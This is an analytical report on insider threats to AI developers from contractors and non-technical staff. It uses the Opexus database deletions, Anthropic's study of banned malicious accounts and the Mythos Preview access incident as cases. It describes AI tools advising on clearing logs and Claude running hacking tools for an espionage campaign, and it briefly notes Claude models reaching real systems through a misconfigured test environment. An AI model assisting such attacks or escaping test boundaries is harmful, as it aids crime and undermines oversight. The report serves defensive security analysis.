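# Contractors, vendors and non-engineering staff as insider threats to AI developers when AI supplies the know-how

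## The people with partial access and the know-how they lacked

An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access to an organisation will use that access to steal, sabotage or pass secrets to others. Developers of advanced AI have particular reason to take this risk seriously because their most valuable assets include model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

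Worries about insiders at AI developers often centre on researchers and engineers, who work with the model weights or close to them. Developers also depend on many people who are not their engineers. Cleaners and guards work in their offices, outside firms label their training data and answer their customers, and technicians employed by other companies maintain the machines that run their models. Most of these people have partial access, meaning they can enter some rooms or use some devices, accounts or data, but cannot reach the most sensitive assets. Many have also lacked the know-how, or technical knowledge, to turn their access into theft, sabotage or concealment.

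Anyone can now get much of that knowledge from AI systems, which can also carry out some of the technical steps. It is unclear how much this matters, because something other than missing know-how may have kept partial access harmless. If missing know-how was the reason, developers have more potential insiders than before and may need to change their vetting (checks on a person's identity, history and reliability, before and during access) and their segmentation (dividing networks, data and buildings so that access to one part gives no path to the others). Otherwise, they may need to change little.

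### Who counts as an insider

The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the part of MI5 that advises organisations on physical and personnel security, defines an insider broadly enough to cover all of these people. *People risks for owners* (2023), its guidance for companies that run data centres, defines an insider as someone who uses, or intends to use, legitimate access to an organisation's assets for unauthorised purposes. The person may be an employee, a contractor, a business partner in the supply chain or a customer. Some take the job to do harm, while others become a threat later, perhaps after their employment has officially ended.

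This definition excludes a worker who opens a malicious attachment by mistake. It also excludes a burglar disguised as a cleaner, who never had legitimate access. It does not require an insider to have any particular level of skill.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), a proposal about the evidence that developers should give regulators, covers a narrower group of employees and contractors who have "privileged access". That group includes an outside engineer with an administrator's account, but probably not a cleaner. According to the proposal, even leading developers acknowledge that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those who work with a state's intelligence service. That acknowledgement concerns skilled people with powerful backing, so it is little help in judging whether a developer could withstand an unskilled insider with an AI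 assistant.

### What each group can touch

A data centre operator often has relatively few of its own staff on site. NPSA lists the other workers there as engineers who support the clients' own equipment and contractors who provide security, cleaning and maintenance. An AI developer's offices have a similar mix.

**Cleaners and guards** can reach desks, whiteboards, waste bins and unattended computers, often at night. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the standard study of how attackers might steal a model, the US research organisation RAND lists cleaning, maintenance and support services among the routes to direct physical access. The service need not involve the sensitive system, because access to a room with a useful device is enough. The tools are also cheap. RAND mentions an $80 USB drive that types commands into any computer it is plugged into, and a $180 cable with a hidden chip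 for remote control.

Anyone can plug in a cable, but a cleaner could not easily have done the rest of the job, which involves choosing the right computer, deciding which commands to run, moving from that computer to the servers that hold the weights, and sending out a file that may run to terabytes without setting off an alarm. In one of RAND's examples, attackers posing as overnight janitors installed devices that record typing at the London office of Sumitomo Mitsui Bank, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds. They had the know-how and needed a cleaner's access, which is the reverse of the case considered here.

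Some secrets can be stolen without technical skill. A guard who photographs a whiteboard, for example, needs to know only which whiteboard is worth photographing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, covers the research techniques and designs that make AI systems better, some of which fit in a few lines of code or a diagram. It cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in eight countries, in which hired testers tried to capture sensitive information by looking at screens and workspaces and succeeded in 91% of attempts.

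**Data annotators** write, label or rank the examples that developers use to train and test models, usually as workers for an outside firm. They see instructions and sample answers, which can reveal what a developer is working on, and their own answers go into the training data. An annotator could leak the instructions with a screenshot, but data poisoning, or planting examples in training data to make the model misbehave, requires much more knowledge. The annotator would have to know what sort of example produces the behaviour, roughly how many are needed, and how to get them past quality checks. RAND counts tampering with annotations as an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, and suggests that such attacks may require less expertise in software flaws and more in machine learning. Some annotation firms recruit specialists who might have that expertise, but people who rank chatbot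 answers for an hourly wage usually would not.

**Outsourced support workers** answer the developer's customers. Their tools typically let them look up an account, read contact or billing details and perhaps reset a login. Copying those records is easy and harms the customers. Moving from the support tool into the developer's internal systems is harder, because the worker has to recognise an overly broad permission and know how to exploit it. A skilled outsider can supply that knowledge. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ got into Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, through a third-party vendor with access to Okta's systems. According to RAND, the group could then reach 366 companies.

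**Data-centre technicians** install servers, replace failed parts and trace cables, so they handle the machines that hold the weights. A technician can walk off with a drive, but if the developer has encrypted it, the technician can't read the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a civilian contractor of the US Navy whom prosecutors charged with removing and reselling computer equipment, including hard drives. The hardware's resale value was reason enough to take it, and selling it required no ability to read what was on it. Some chips go further than encrypted storage and keep data secret even from whoever runs the machine, which engineers call confidential computing. Attackers have frozen memory chips with liquid nitrogen, disturbed a chip's clock and fired lasers at single transistors to defeat various kinds of protective hardware. RAND judged in 2024 that probably only large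 organisations that carry out physical attacks at scale develop such expertise.

**Staff of cloud and hardware vendors** fit the pattern least well. They may administer the computers that a developer rents, write the low-level software in its equipment, or monitor its security alerts. Many are engineers, and they are less likely to lack general skill than knowledge of the developer's systems, such as which of many thousands of machines matter and how the files are arranged. An AI assistant can help them read unfamiliar code and logs, but it probably adds less to their abilities than to a cleaner's. The group also includes people with less technical jobs and useful access. Attackers reached the network of the US retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial information of 110 million customers.

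### How RAND classifies insiders

RAND's 2024 study supplies much of the vocabulary people use to discuss the security of AI developers. It defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers that a system at each level should stop. It groups these attackers into five matching classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, each with an upper limit on people, time and money.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Skill and time, at most | Budget | Access at the start |
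|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | None |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months; insiders have much less | $1 million; insiders have much less | None for syndicates, significant for insiders |
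| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | 100 experienced people, a year | $10 million | State resources, such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State-level access built up over decades |

SL2 does not cover insiders. RAND acknowledges this and adds that insiders are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, lead author of the 2024 study, criticised version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. He objected that SL2 stops neither crime syndicates nor insiders.

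Insiders first appear at SL3, in the same class as crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups and industrial spies. RAND groups them because a robust defence against any of these attackers takes a comparable investment. The measures only partly overlap, so the SL3 benchmark includes the measures against all of them. RAND acknowledges that insiders have far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but they have access. Its example is a senior member of the research team. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definition unchanged in July 2026.

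The 2024 study also scores how feasible 38 ways of stealing weights are for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The scores are a rough average of expert opinion from 32 interviews, two of them with specialists in insider threats. Where a class contains very different attackers, the score is for the member most capable of the attack in question.

Scoring a class by its most capable member is a sensible way to choose defences, because a control that stops a syndicate or a senior researcher from copying the weights will usually stop a cleaner too. But the scores can't be used to tell whether cleaners have become more dangerous. If an AI assistant gave every cleaner and guard at a company the abilities of a competent engineer, the OC3 scores would stay the same, because the most capable member of the class would be no more capable than before.

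RAND's scale also has no natural place for a cleaner, because it deliberately combines expertise, money, staff and prior access. A cleaner has the skill of an OC1 amateur or less, but OC1 attackers start with no access. Attackers who start with access are in OC3, where the example insider is a senior researcher. The scores also estimate the chance that a single operation succeeds, and RAND warns that many attempts would raise the chance that at least one does. If AI makes more people capable of an attack, the scores would not reflect the added risk, because the number of possible attempts rises while the score for each stays the same.

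This was more a matter of scope than oversight. The study covered the theft of weights, excluded data poisoning, and noted that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially over time. Nevo has since written that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with few resources.

### The argument that AI closes the gap

Lynsey Wolf manages investigations at DTEX Systems, which sells software that watches for insider risk. According to Insights from Analytics' *The Hidden Threat* (2025), she said at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 that really malicious and technically skilled insiders used to be rare, perhaps one or two per cent of the threats her team saw. In her view, insiders no longer need such skill, because people without it "just go ask AI to do the technical work".

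Wolf sees many investigations, so her impression deserves some weight. But her employer benefits if companies worry about insiders, and the published account includes no count of cases that depended on AI. Her percentage is the share of threats that involved a skilled and malicious person, not the share of a workforce that has the skill.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made a more general version of the argument in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* in July 2026. For most of history, he writes, skill and ability were the same thing, because one had to understand a system to break into it. Ready-made hacking tools began to separate them, and AI is separating them much faster, since current models can carry out attacks with little direction. He also argues that doctors rarely poison people and bridge engineers rarely bring down bridges, though they know how, because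 the long training that gives them the skill also gives them a professional ethic. Someone who gets the ability from an AI system has not been through that training.

Schneier writes about attackers in general, and his argument does not automatically apply to contractors. Unlike an anonymous hacker abroad, a guard or a support worker has usually passed some checks, has a wage to lose and is easy to identify afterwards. His claim about uplift does apply, where uplift is the improvement in what a person can do with AI help over what the same person could do with other available resources. That claim has some support from outside the workplace. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) found that technical skill only weakly predicted AI uplift among 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity.

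### The objection that access and motive were scarcer

The main objection is that most insiders were held back by a lack of access or motive, not a lack of know-how. Few people at an AI developer have legitimate access to anything worth stealing, and very few of them want to steal it. Someone with both access and motive could generally work out how to do it themselves.

Several sources support this objection. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), the closing report of a US intelligence research programme on tampered AI models, describes legitimate access as the insider's great advantage, because it spares them the elaborate intrusion that an outsider needs. The report cites an intern who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model as evidence that even junior insiders can do serious damage. This case supports the objection less than it first appears to, because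 the intern allegedly altered code and so had technical skill despite being junior.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues provide better support. The twenty experts they consulted judged several ways of obtaining a developer's research secrets feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. These included exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. Such attacks work mainly because the defender's people and procedures fail, and they require little sophistication. If a hobbyist with no access can use an exposed password, a contractor who finds one on a desk can too.

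A would-be insider can also look for a partner. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Flashpoint, a company that monitors criminal forums, found about 34 dark web posts a day about insider threats. Three quarters of the posts it tallied came from insiders selling access, according to TechRadar's *Are employees to blame for rise in insider access threats?*. The figures cover all industries and count posts rather than completed attacks, but they suggest that people with access and a motive already know where to find someone with the skills they lack.

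A defender of Wolf's position can answer that using a partner is harder and riskier than using an AI model. The insider has to find a partner by advertising in places that companies like Flashpoint watch, then split the proceeds and trust a criminal. An insider who runs an AI model on their own computer avoids all of this. The disagreement therefore depends partly on how hard it used to be to borrow know-how, and partly on the type of harm. The objection looks strong for selling customer records or photographing a screen, but much weaker for poisoning a model or extracting weights from protected hardware, where almost nobody in the groups above could have done the work.

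### An illustrative calculation

NPSA holds that harmful behaviour requires capability, opportunity and motivation together, as *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports. One can turn this into a rough formula:

expected capable insiders = headcount × share willing × share with the know-how × share whose access gives a usable path

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer has 2,000 contractors and 200 engineers, and one person in a thousand in either group is willing to do serious harm. Without AI, 2% of the contractors know how to do it, and a quarter of those have access they could use for it. With AI, the share who know how rises to 20%. Among the engineers, 90% know how, and all have access they could use.

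| Group | Headcount | Willing | With the know-how | With a usable path | Expected capable insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors without AI | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Contractors with AI | 2,000 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Engineers | 200 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.18 |

A result of 0.01 means that a hundred such companies would have one capable insider among all their contractors. With AI they would have ten, compared with eighteen among their engineers. An individual engineer is still 18 times as great a risk as an individual contractor, down from 180 times without AI. Contractors as a group go from a negligible part of the problem to more than a third of it.

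A tenfold rise in know-how produces a tenfold rise in capable insiders, even though the share of contractors willing to do harm, 0.001, is by far the smallest in the table and keeps every total low. To show that AI changes little, a critic has to argue that the starting figure of 0.02 for know-how is too low. If half of the contractors could already do the harm in question, or could easily find someone to help, the expected number would be 0.25 before AI, and AI assistance could at most double it. The right figure depends on the attack as well as the person, and may be close to 1 for photographing a whiteboard and close to 0 for opening a protected chip. A developer could cancel the whole effect of AI in the example by cutting the formula's last factor, the share of contractors with a usable path, from 0.25 to 0.025.

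The arithmetic is only a rough guide. It counts people without accounting for how much damage each could do, and an engineer who copies the weights could do more than a support worker who copies an address list. It also treats the factors as independent, but they probably aren't, because a person who means to do harm has a reason to learn how and to seek a job with useful access. If 20% of *willing* contractors had the know-how all along, compared with 2% of all contractors, the true figure without AI was already 0.1. A spy trained and placed by a foreign state would score high on every factor but would not show up in an average over the workforce.

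Know-how may also make people more willing to act. Some people who would never spend months learning to break into a network might try it if the attempt took an evening and seemed likely to work. If AI raised the contractors' know-how to 0.2 and doubled the share who were willing to 0.002, the expected number of capable insiders among them would be 0.2, slightly more than among the engineers.

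## The Opexus contractors who deleted 96 government databases

In February 2025 Opexus, a software company in Washington, D.C., dismissed two of its engineers, the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. According to US prosecutors, Muneeb then deleted about 96 databases of government records in under an hour and, while doing so, asked an AI tool how to erase the traces. The court records show when he asked each question and made several of the deletions, so we can separate what the AI tool supplied from what the brothers could already do.

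Opexus sold software to more than 45 federal agencies and kept some of their data on its own servers in Ashburn, Virginia. Opexus chose and employed the brothers, so to the agencies they were a supplier's staff. An AI developer is in the same position as the agencies when another firm runs its support desk or stores its records.

### From the first theft to the last deletion

The misuse began before the dismissal. According to *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*, a Justice Department press release from May 2026, Muneeb asked his brother Sohaib on 1 February 2025 for the password of someone who had complained to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that handles workplace discrimination. Opexus maintained the website where people filed these complaints. Sohaib queried the EEOC database and gave Muneeb the password, which then gave access to the person's email account.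 Sohaib had access to the database and knew how to use it, and the prosecutors mention no AI tool at this stage.

Claims Journal's *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article, describes how a customer's background check led Opexus to dismiss the brothers. Opexus had asked Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The job would have given him access to sensitive banking data, so the FDIC required a background check. Its officials found that both brothers had criminal records for hacking and warned Opexus's head of information security. On 18 February the company dismissed both men in an online meeting with its human resources staff.

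The times below come from the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2026), the expanded charges that prosecutors filed in January 2026. All are approximate.

| Time on 18 February 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses both men and disables Sohaib's Windows account and remote connection |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to reach the company network and fails; Muneeb gets in and tells him so |
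| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb shuts other users out of an agency's database, then deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a database of the Department of Homeland Security |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear system logs after deleting databases |
| 5:14 p.m. | Sohaib predicts a police raid, and the brothers talk about cleaning up |
| 5:44 p.m. | Muneeb asks the AI tool how to clear the logs of a particular version of Windows Server |
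| 5:52 p.m. | The deletions end, at about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies about 1,805 EEOC files from his company laptop to a USB drive |

Muneeb locked everyone else out of the first database and deleted it three minutes before he first consulted the AI tool. Over the whole period, he deleted one database every 35 seconds on average. Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that investigated the breach in early 2025, counted a little over 30 deleted databases. Prosecutors later put the number at 96.

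Some of the data was permanently lost. According to Bloomberg's article in Claims Journal, several agencies wrote that they had lost every request for government records filed under the Freedom of Information Act over four days, starting on 14 February. That gap is consistent with the last usable backup dating from 14 February. If so, the backups did more to limit the damage than any control on what an engineer could delete.

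### The plea and the verdict

Police arrested the brothers in December 2025. On 15 April 2026 both signed plea agreements, and Muneeb pleaded guilty to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Justice Department's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. The wire fraud had little to do with the deletions. Prosecutors had accused him of taking about 5,400 usernames and passwords from Opexus's network and trying them on other websites, gaining access to hundreds of people's email accounts and, as late as December 2025, a stranger's airline miles.

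Sohaib backed out of pleading guilty in the middle of his hearing, when the judge asked whether the plea was his own choice and he answered no. But he had already signed a statement of facts, and the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) allowed prosecutors to use it at his trial. On 7 May 2026 a jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, password trafficking and possessing firearms as a convicted felon. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court first planned to sentence him on 9 September. The Justice Department's page on the case, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing on 16 December 2026 but does not specify which brother it is for.

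The convictions do not settle what role AI played, because a jury can find that two people conspired to commit computer fraud without deciding whether a chatbot made any difference. The known details of that role come from the charges, and the department's announcement of the verdict does not mention an AI tool.

### What the AI tool added

Both questions in the indictment are about logs, the records a server keeps of what its users do. Prosecutors also alleged more broadly that the brothers turned to an AI tool whenever they did not know the database commands they needed. If that included the commands for the deletions, AI would have contributed more to the harm. But the Justice Department lists no question about deleting databases, and Muneeb's first deletions came before either of the questions it does list. On this evidence, he deleted the databases without the tool's help and used it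 to try to hide what he had done.

It is unclear how good the AI tool's answers were. The prosecutors alleged that the brothers deleted event logs as well as databases, but not that they followed the tool's advice in doing so. The concealment did not prevent detection. Mandiant traced the copied files and the deletions to Muneeb's user account within months. The prosecutors could date his actions to the minute, and they listed his questions to the AI tool among the acts in furtherance of the conspiracy.

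The two men had little chance of concealing their role. Both had hacking convictions, and dozens of databases disappeared within an hour of their dismissal, so Opexus did not need a log to know whom to suspect. Good advice about logs could be far more useful to someone who quietly copies files over several months while staying in the job, because that person depends on nobody looking.

The AI tool's contribution looks even smaller when compared with the alternatives, as the definition of uplift requires. Administrators clear and archive logs for ordinary reasons, and a trained engineer could probably have found the same information in a manual or with a search engine. The tool may have saved Muneeb time, which has some value to a person whose access could end at any moment, although he turned out to have most of an hour.

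### What the brothers already had

The Akhters were unusually able technical staff. They graduated in electrical engineering from George Mason University at 19, took master's degrees in computer engineering, and won a cybersecurity research grant from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Opexus hired them as engineers, and their work gave them access to two of its main products, one for managing agencies' audits and investigations and the other for handling public records requests.

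The brothers had committed similar crimes before, when there was no AI tool to ask. The Justice Department's October 2015 press release, *Twin Brothers Sentenced for Wire Fraud*, lists several schemes from 2013 to 2015, most of which relied on contract work. While working for a data company in Maryland, Muneeb broke into its database of federal contracts to help the brothers' own firm write better bids. He also planted code on the company's servers that voted for him in an online contest. Sohaib, a contractor at the State Department, looked up personal data on dozens of people, including a federal agent investigating him.

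One of these schemes resembles the attacks that people fear from cleaners and maintenance workers. Sohaib tried to hide an electronic device behind a wall in a State Department building, which might have let the brothers collect data from the department's computers remotely. He gave up because he broke the device while installing it. He had the access, the motive and a brother who could help with the technology, but he failed at the manual work, where an AI assistant would have been of limited use.

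The case is therefore only a partial test of the claim that AI turns people with access but no know-how into serious threats. It confirms that an insider with live access will ask an AI tool for help during a crime, but this insider was already capable of the crime without AI.

The case also suggests why clear examples of insiders using AI to make up for missing skills may be uncommon. Employers mostly give powerful accounts to people whose jobs require technical skill, so people with the access usually have the know-how too. AI could matter most for the exceptions, who have more access than their work requires. Opexus may have had some such employees. On the day he was dismissed, Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees to warn them that the company let people without clearance work on their data and that everyone used the same username and password for its databases. He was angry and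 had reason to embarrass the company, and the FBI set out to check his claims. If he was right about the shared password, anyone at Opexus who learned it would have had an engineer's level of access, even with no technical training.

### Why one brother got in and the other did not

The two brothers had similar training, the same criminal history and the same grievance. At 4:55 p.m., five minutes after they lost their jobs in the same meeting, both tried to get into the network. Sohaib failed because Opexus had disabled his account and remote connection, but it had left Muneeb's working, and he deleted 96 databases.

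Real incidents seldom allow so close a comparison, and this one suggests that offboarding, the withdrawal of accounts, devices and building access when a person's work ends, would have stopped the deletions. Opexus evidently knew how to do this, since it did it promptly for one of the brothers. Its own review found that the brothers had kept administrative access while they were being offboarded, and the company later said its human resources staff had not followed procedure. The comparison is weaker because Sohaib had no reason to look for another way in once his brother was connected. Still, if both accounts had been disabled, the brothers would have had to break in from outside, and asking how to clear logs would not have helped them do that.

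Prompt offboarding would not have stopped everything. The EEOC files that Muneeb copied in the evening were on his company laptop, which he still had at home, so he could take them without network access. To prevent this, Opexus would have had to lock the laptop remotely or set it up in advance to block USB drives. No dismissal procedure could have stopped Sohaib from looking up the password on 1 February, because he was then an employee in good standing. If the system had stored passwords only in scrambled form, as most well-run websites do, he would have found nothing useful to pass on.

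The loss was also so large because one engineer's account could destroy many agencies' records in quick succession, and nothing interrupted him for almost an hour. In February 2026, Bill Cassidy, the Republican chair of the Senate committee on health, education, labour and pensions, asked Opexus why it had not ended both men's access at once and what safeguards it had against mass deletion (Senate HELP Committee, 2026). Requiring a second person to approve the deletion of a live database would have stopped Muneeb even with a working account. Limiting each account to a few customers' data would have protected most of the 96 databases. Both measures would work equally well against a skilled engineer and a novice with an AI assistant.

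### How the background checks missed the convictions

Opexus ran background checks on the brothers before it hired them. According to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*, the company told reporters that the checks covered seven years and were in line with government and industry practice. The brothers had pleaded guilty in June 2015. Muneeb started at Opexus eight years and three months later, and Sohaib eight years and nine months later, so their convictions fell outside the seven-year period.

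The seven years before Muneeb and Sohaib joined Opexus still held signs of their convictions. In October 2015, the court had sentenced Muneeb to 39 months in prison and Sohaib to 24, each followed by three years of supervised release, so both were probably still in prison when those seven years began. The Record's *Virginia brothers charged with hacking, deleting federal databases holding FOIA info* notes that Muneeb later went back to prison for repeatedly breaking the terms of his release. An interviewer who asked each man to account for the whole seven years and confirmed the answers with former employers would have found a gap. A web search for their names would have been quicker, since newspapers had covered the case widely.

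Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, which would have caught both men when they applied. But if the period runs back from the day of the check to the date of conviction, a ten-year check would no longer have caught the Akhters by December 2025, when the company described the new rule, because the tenth anniversary of their sentencing had passed two months earlier. Any fixed period eventually excludes old convictions, and for work with direct access to sensitive data, it makes little sense to treat a conviction for abusing such access as too old to matter.

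Sohaib told Bloomberg that Opexus had hired him on the understanding that his security clearances would come through later. He said they never did, and that the company kept moving him from one task to another. If so, Opexus made a separate mistake by giving him access before his vetting was complete, and it let him keep that access for almost a year without the clearances. The FDIC, by contrast, insisted on its check before he started, and found the convictions.

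Checks that rely on what applicants disclose can fail when applicants lie. In October 2014, Muneeb lied about his hacking and his employment history on a government background form and still got the job with a defence contractor.

None of these failures had anything to do with AI. Better vetting would have kept the brothers out because of their record, whatever tools they used. It would be less useful against the people this report is mainly concerned with, such as a support worker with no convictions who has never thought of breaking into anything. The change that matters is what AI enables such a person to do, and a criminal records search cannot detect that.

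### AI help for people without these skills

The Akhters' history shows how little AI added for two trained hackers. The evidence on how much it adds for someone without that training is weaker. The ideal experiment would give novices a realistic internal account and a target, let some use an AI model and the rest only a search engine, and count how many in each group succeeded. Of the two closest sources, one studied real attackers but had no comparison group, and the other tested AI models but didn't involve novices.

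Guru and colleagues provide the first, in the study of 832 banned accounts described above. They scored each account out of 100 for the risk its use of AI created, with up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and evasiveness, 35 for what the model could contribute, and 30 for the actual or likely harm. Between the first and second halves of the year to March 2026, the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% to 56%. They also saw more people of low and middling skill using the models during live operations, whereas earlier such people had mostly used them to prepare.

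One would expect this pattern if AI were making up for missing know-how, but it does not measure uplift, because nobody knows what the same people would have managed without AI. The team acknowledges that better detection may account for some of the increase. The sample also includes only people who had already decided to attempt something malicious and had left enough evidence for Anthropic to ban them.

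The finding that skill only weakly predicts risk also needs care. The correlation between an account's technical skill and the rest of its score was 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation in the scores. But Claude, Anthropic's own model, graded skill from users' prompts and the tools they used, which could mislead. Muneeb Akhter's two questions, for example, are short, badly typed requests for basic information, and someone who saw nothing else might take him for a beginner. Skilled people also ask simple questions when they are in a hurry. If this makes the grades noisy, the true correlation between skill and risk could be well above 0.28.

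About 84% of the attackers used AI to avoid detection or get around defences, as Muneeb did. Only 54 of the 832, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer in a network to others. This is the hard part for a cleaner or support worker who starts with one ordinary device. The low figure is little guide to how well AI would help such an insider, because most outside attackers never get far enough into a network to need lateral movement, whereas an insider starts there.

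The operation that Guru and colleagues describe at greatest length also took skill. It was an espionage campaign that broke into government systems in several countries and received the maximum score of 100. Its operators connected Claude to a set of standard hacking tools so that the model could carry out most steps by itself, while they chose the targets and controlled the final removal of data. An untrained contractor would have found it difficult to design this arrangement. It is unclear how long this will stay difficult, since anyone can reuse such a set-up once somebody has packaged it.

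Tests of the models suggest that the remaining demands on the user are shrinking. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports results from XBOW, a company that uses AI to look for security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws in XBOW's tests, and its successor GPT-5.5 missed 10%. GPT-5.5 also did better without a program's source code than GPT-5 did with it. By August 2026, cheaper models, including some that anyone can download, could complete moderately complex tasks that they would have lost track of six months earlier. A user can afford to run such a model repeatedly until an attempt succeeds.

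Downloadable models also matter because their use can go unrecorded. Anthropic could study and ban its 832 accounts because their owners were using its service. An insider who runs a model on a home computer leaves no record with any provider and will not appear in a study of this kind.

Newer models have overtaken those in both sources. The tool Muneeb consulted in February 2025 is older still, and as far as the charges show, he used it only to get written answers. By contrast, 80% of the accounts in Anthropic's study had misused Claude Code, which lets the model run commands itself. The modest help Muneeb received is therefore a poor guide to what an insider could get today.

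XBOW's results do not transfer easily to a person who starts inside a company. XBOW tested attacks on web applications, and a contractor with a working login does not need to break into one. The contractor must instead work in unfamiliar internal systems that no public model has been trained on, using devices that the employer may be monitoring. A novice also lacks the experience to notice when the model is wrong. In other respects, an insider is better placed than the test set-up. A support worker knows which colleagues have wide permissions, what the internal tools are called and when nobody is paying attention, and can tell the model all of this.

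How much skill an insider needs probably depends on the harm. Suppose Opexus had left an administrator's account open for a dismissed receptionist with a grudge and a current AI model. Deleting databases is a normal function of such an account, and a model willing to help could very likely have talked the receptionist through it or done it directly. Muneeb's training made him faster and more confident, but he was able to do the damage because he had the account. Finding one valuable file among many systems, copying it unnoticed and staying employed afterwards would have required much more judgement from the receptionist or the model.

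## The contractor account and Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, a contractor with permission to evaluate some of Anthropic's AI models reportedly used that permission to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was withholding from the public. The contractor belonged to a small online group of AI enthusiasts, who had been using the model for two weeks when Bloomberg first reported this. Unlike the Akhters, the group destroyed nothing, and nobody has reported that an AI tool helped them get in.

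Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld it from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the company gave access to launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to around 40 other organisations, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model to find ways to take over computers remotely, left it running overnight, and found working attacks in the morning. The model was therefore a source of the know-how that many insiders lack, at least for people who can already program.

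### How the group got in

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, relied on one unnamed person and documents its reporters saw. The person also showed them screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, which are good evidence that the group had access but little evidence of how it gained access.

Slashdot's post of the same title reproduces the main details. The group met in a private channel on Discord, a chat service, and looked for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that searched public websites. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software. To find Mythos Preview, the group guessed its web location from the format Anthropic had used for other models. It knew that format from details leaked in a breach at Mercor, a company that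 supplies training data to several AI developers.

Bloomberg's wording implies that its source was the contractor, who had an obvious interest in making the episode sound harmless. The source said that the group wanted to play with new models, not wreak havoc, and had built simple websites instead of asking for anything related to hacking. But the stated reason for avoiding hacking requests was to escape detection by Anthropic, so the members evidently knew that they were not supposed to have access. The source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

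### What Anthropic confirmed, and where accounts differ

Anthropic confirmed much less. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of its vendors' environments, and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Particle.news' *Anthropic Probes Unauthorized Access to Mythos During Restricted Trial* adds that the environment was a development system for outside vendors, separate from the systems that serve paying customers. These statements don't establish when the group got in, whether it used the Mercor details or whether it reached other models. Anthropic also commented within days of the story, when its investigators might not yet have found everything.

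Bloomberg reported that the group had access on the day Anthropic announced the model, 7 April. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* gives 10 April and calls it launch day, which conflicts with the announcement date. Information Security Buzz says the group made many failed attempts after the model's debut before it succeeded. Both accounts cite Bloomberg and offer no evidence of their own, so 7 April is the better date, although it still depends on Bloomberg's source.

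The disagreement over the contractor matters more, because the contractor's role determines whether this was an insider case. In Bloomberg's version, the contractor knowingly used legitimate access for an unauthorised purpose, which fits NPSA's definition of an insider. Tom's Hardware says the contractor got in alone and then gave colleagues access to the model. Rankiteo's *Anthropic and Microsoft* blames accounts and access keys that contractors shared, while PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* says that attackers used compromised credentials. If PointGuard AI were right, the contractor might have been a victim and the group outsiders. Breached.company says the contractor's credentials "still functioned", which would suggest an offboarding failure like the one at Opexus. Bloomberg spoke to someone involved, so its version deserves the most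 weight.

Anthropic has apparently never published what its investigation found or what it changed as a result. Its *Security* page, which lists the company's posts on the subject, shows none about the incident from 30 July to early December 2026. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) describes changes made after a different set of incidents, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during tests because a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment had given them internet access. Those incidents were another case in which a boundary failed in an outside company's test environment, though they involved no disloyal contractor.

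### Using a model without having its weights

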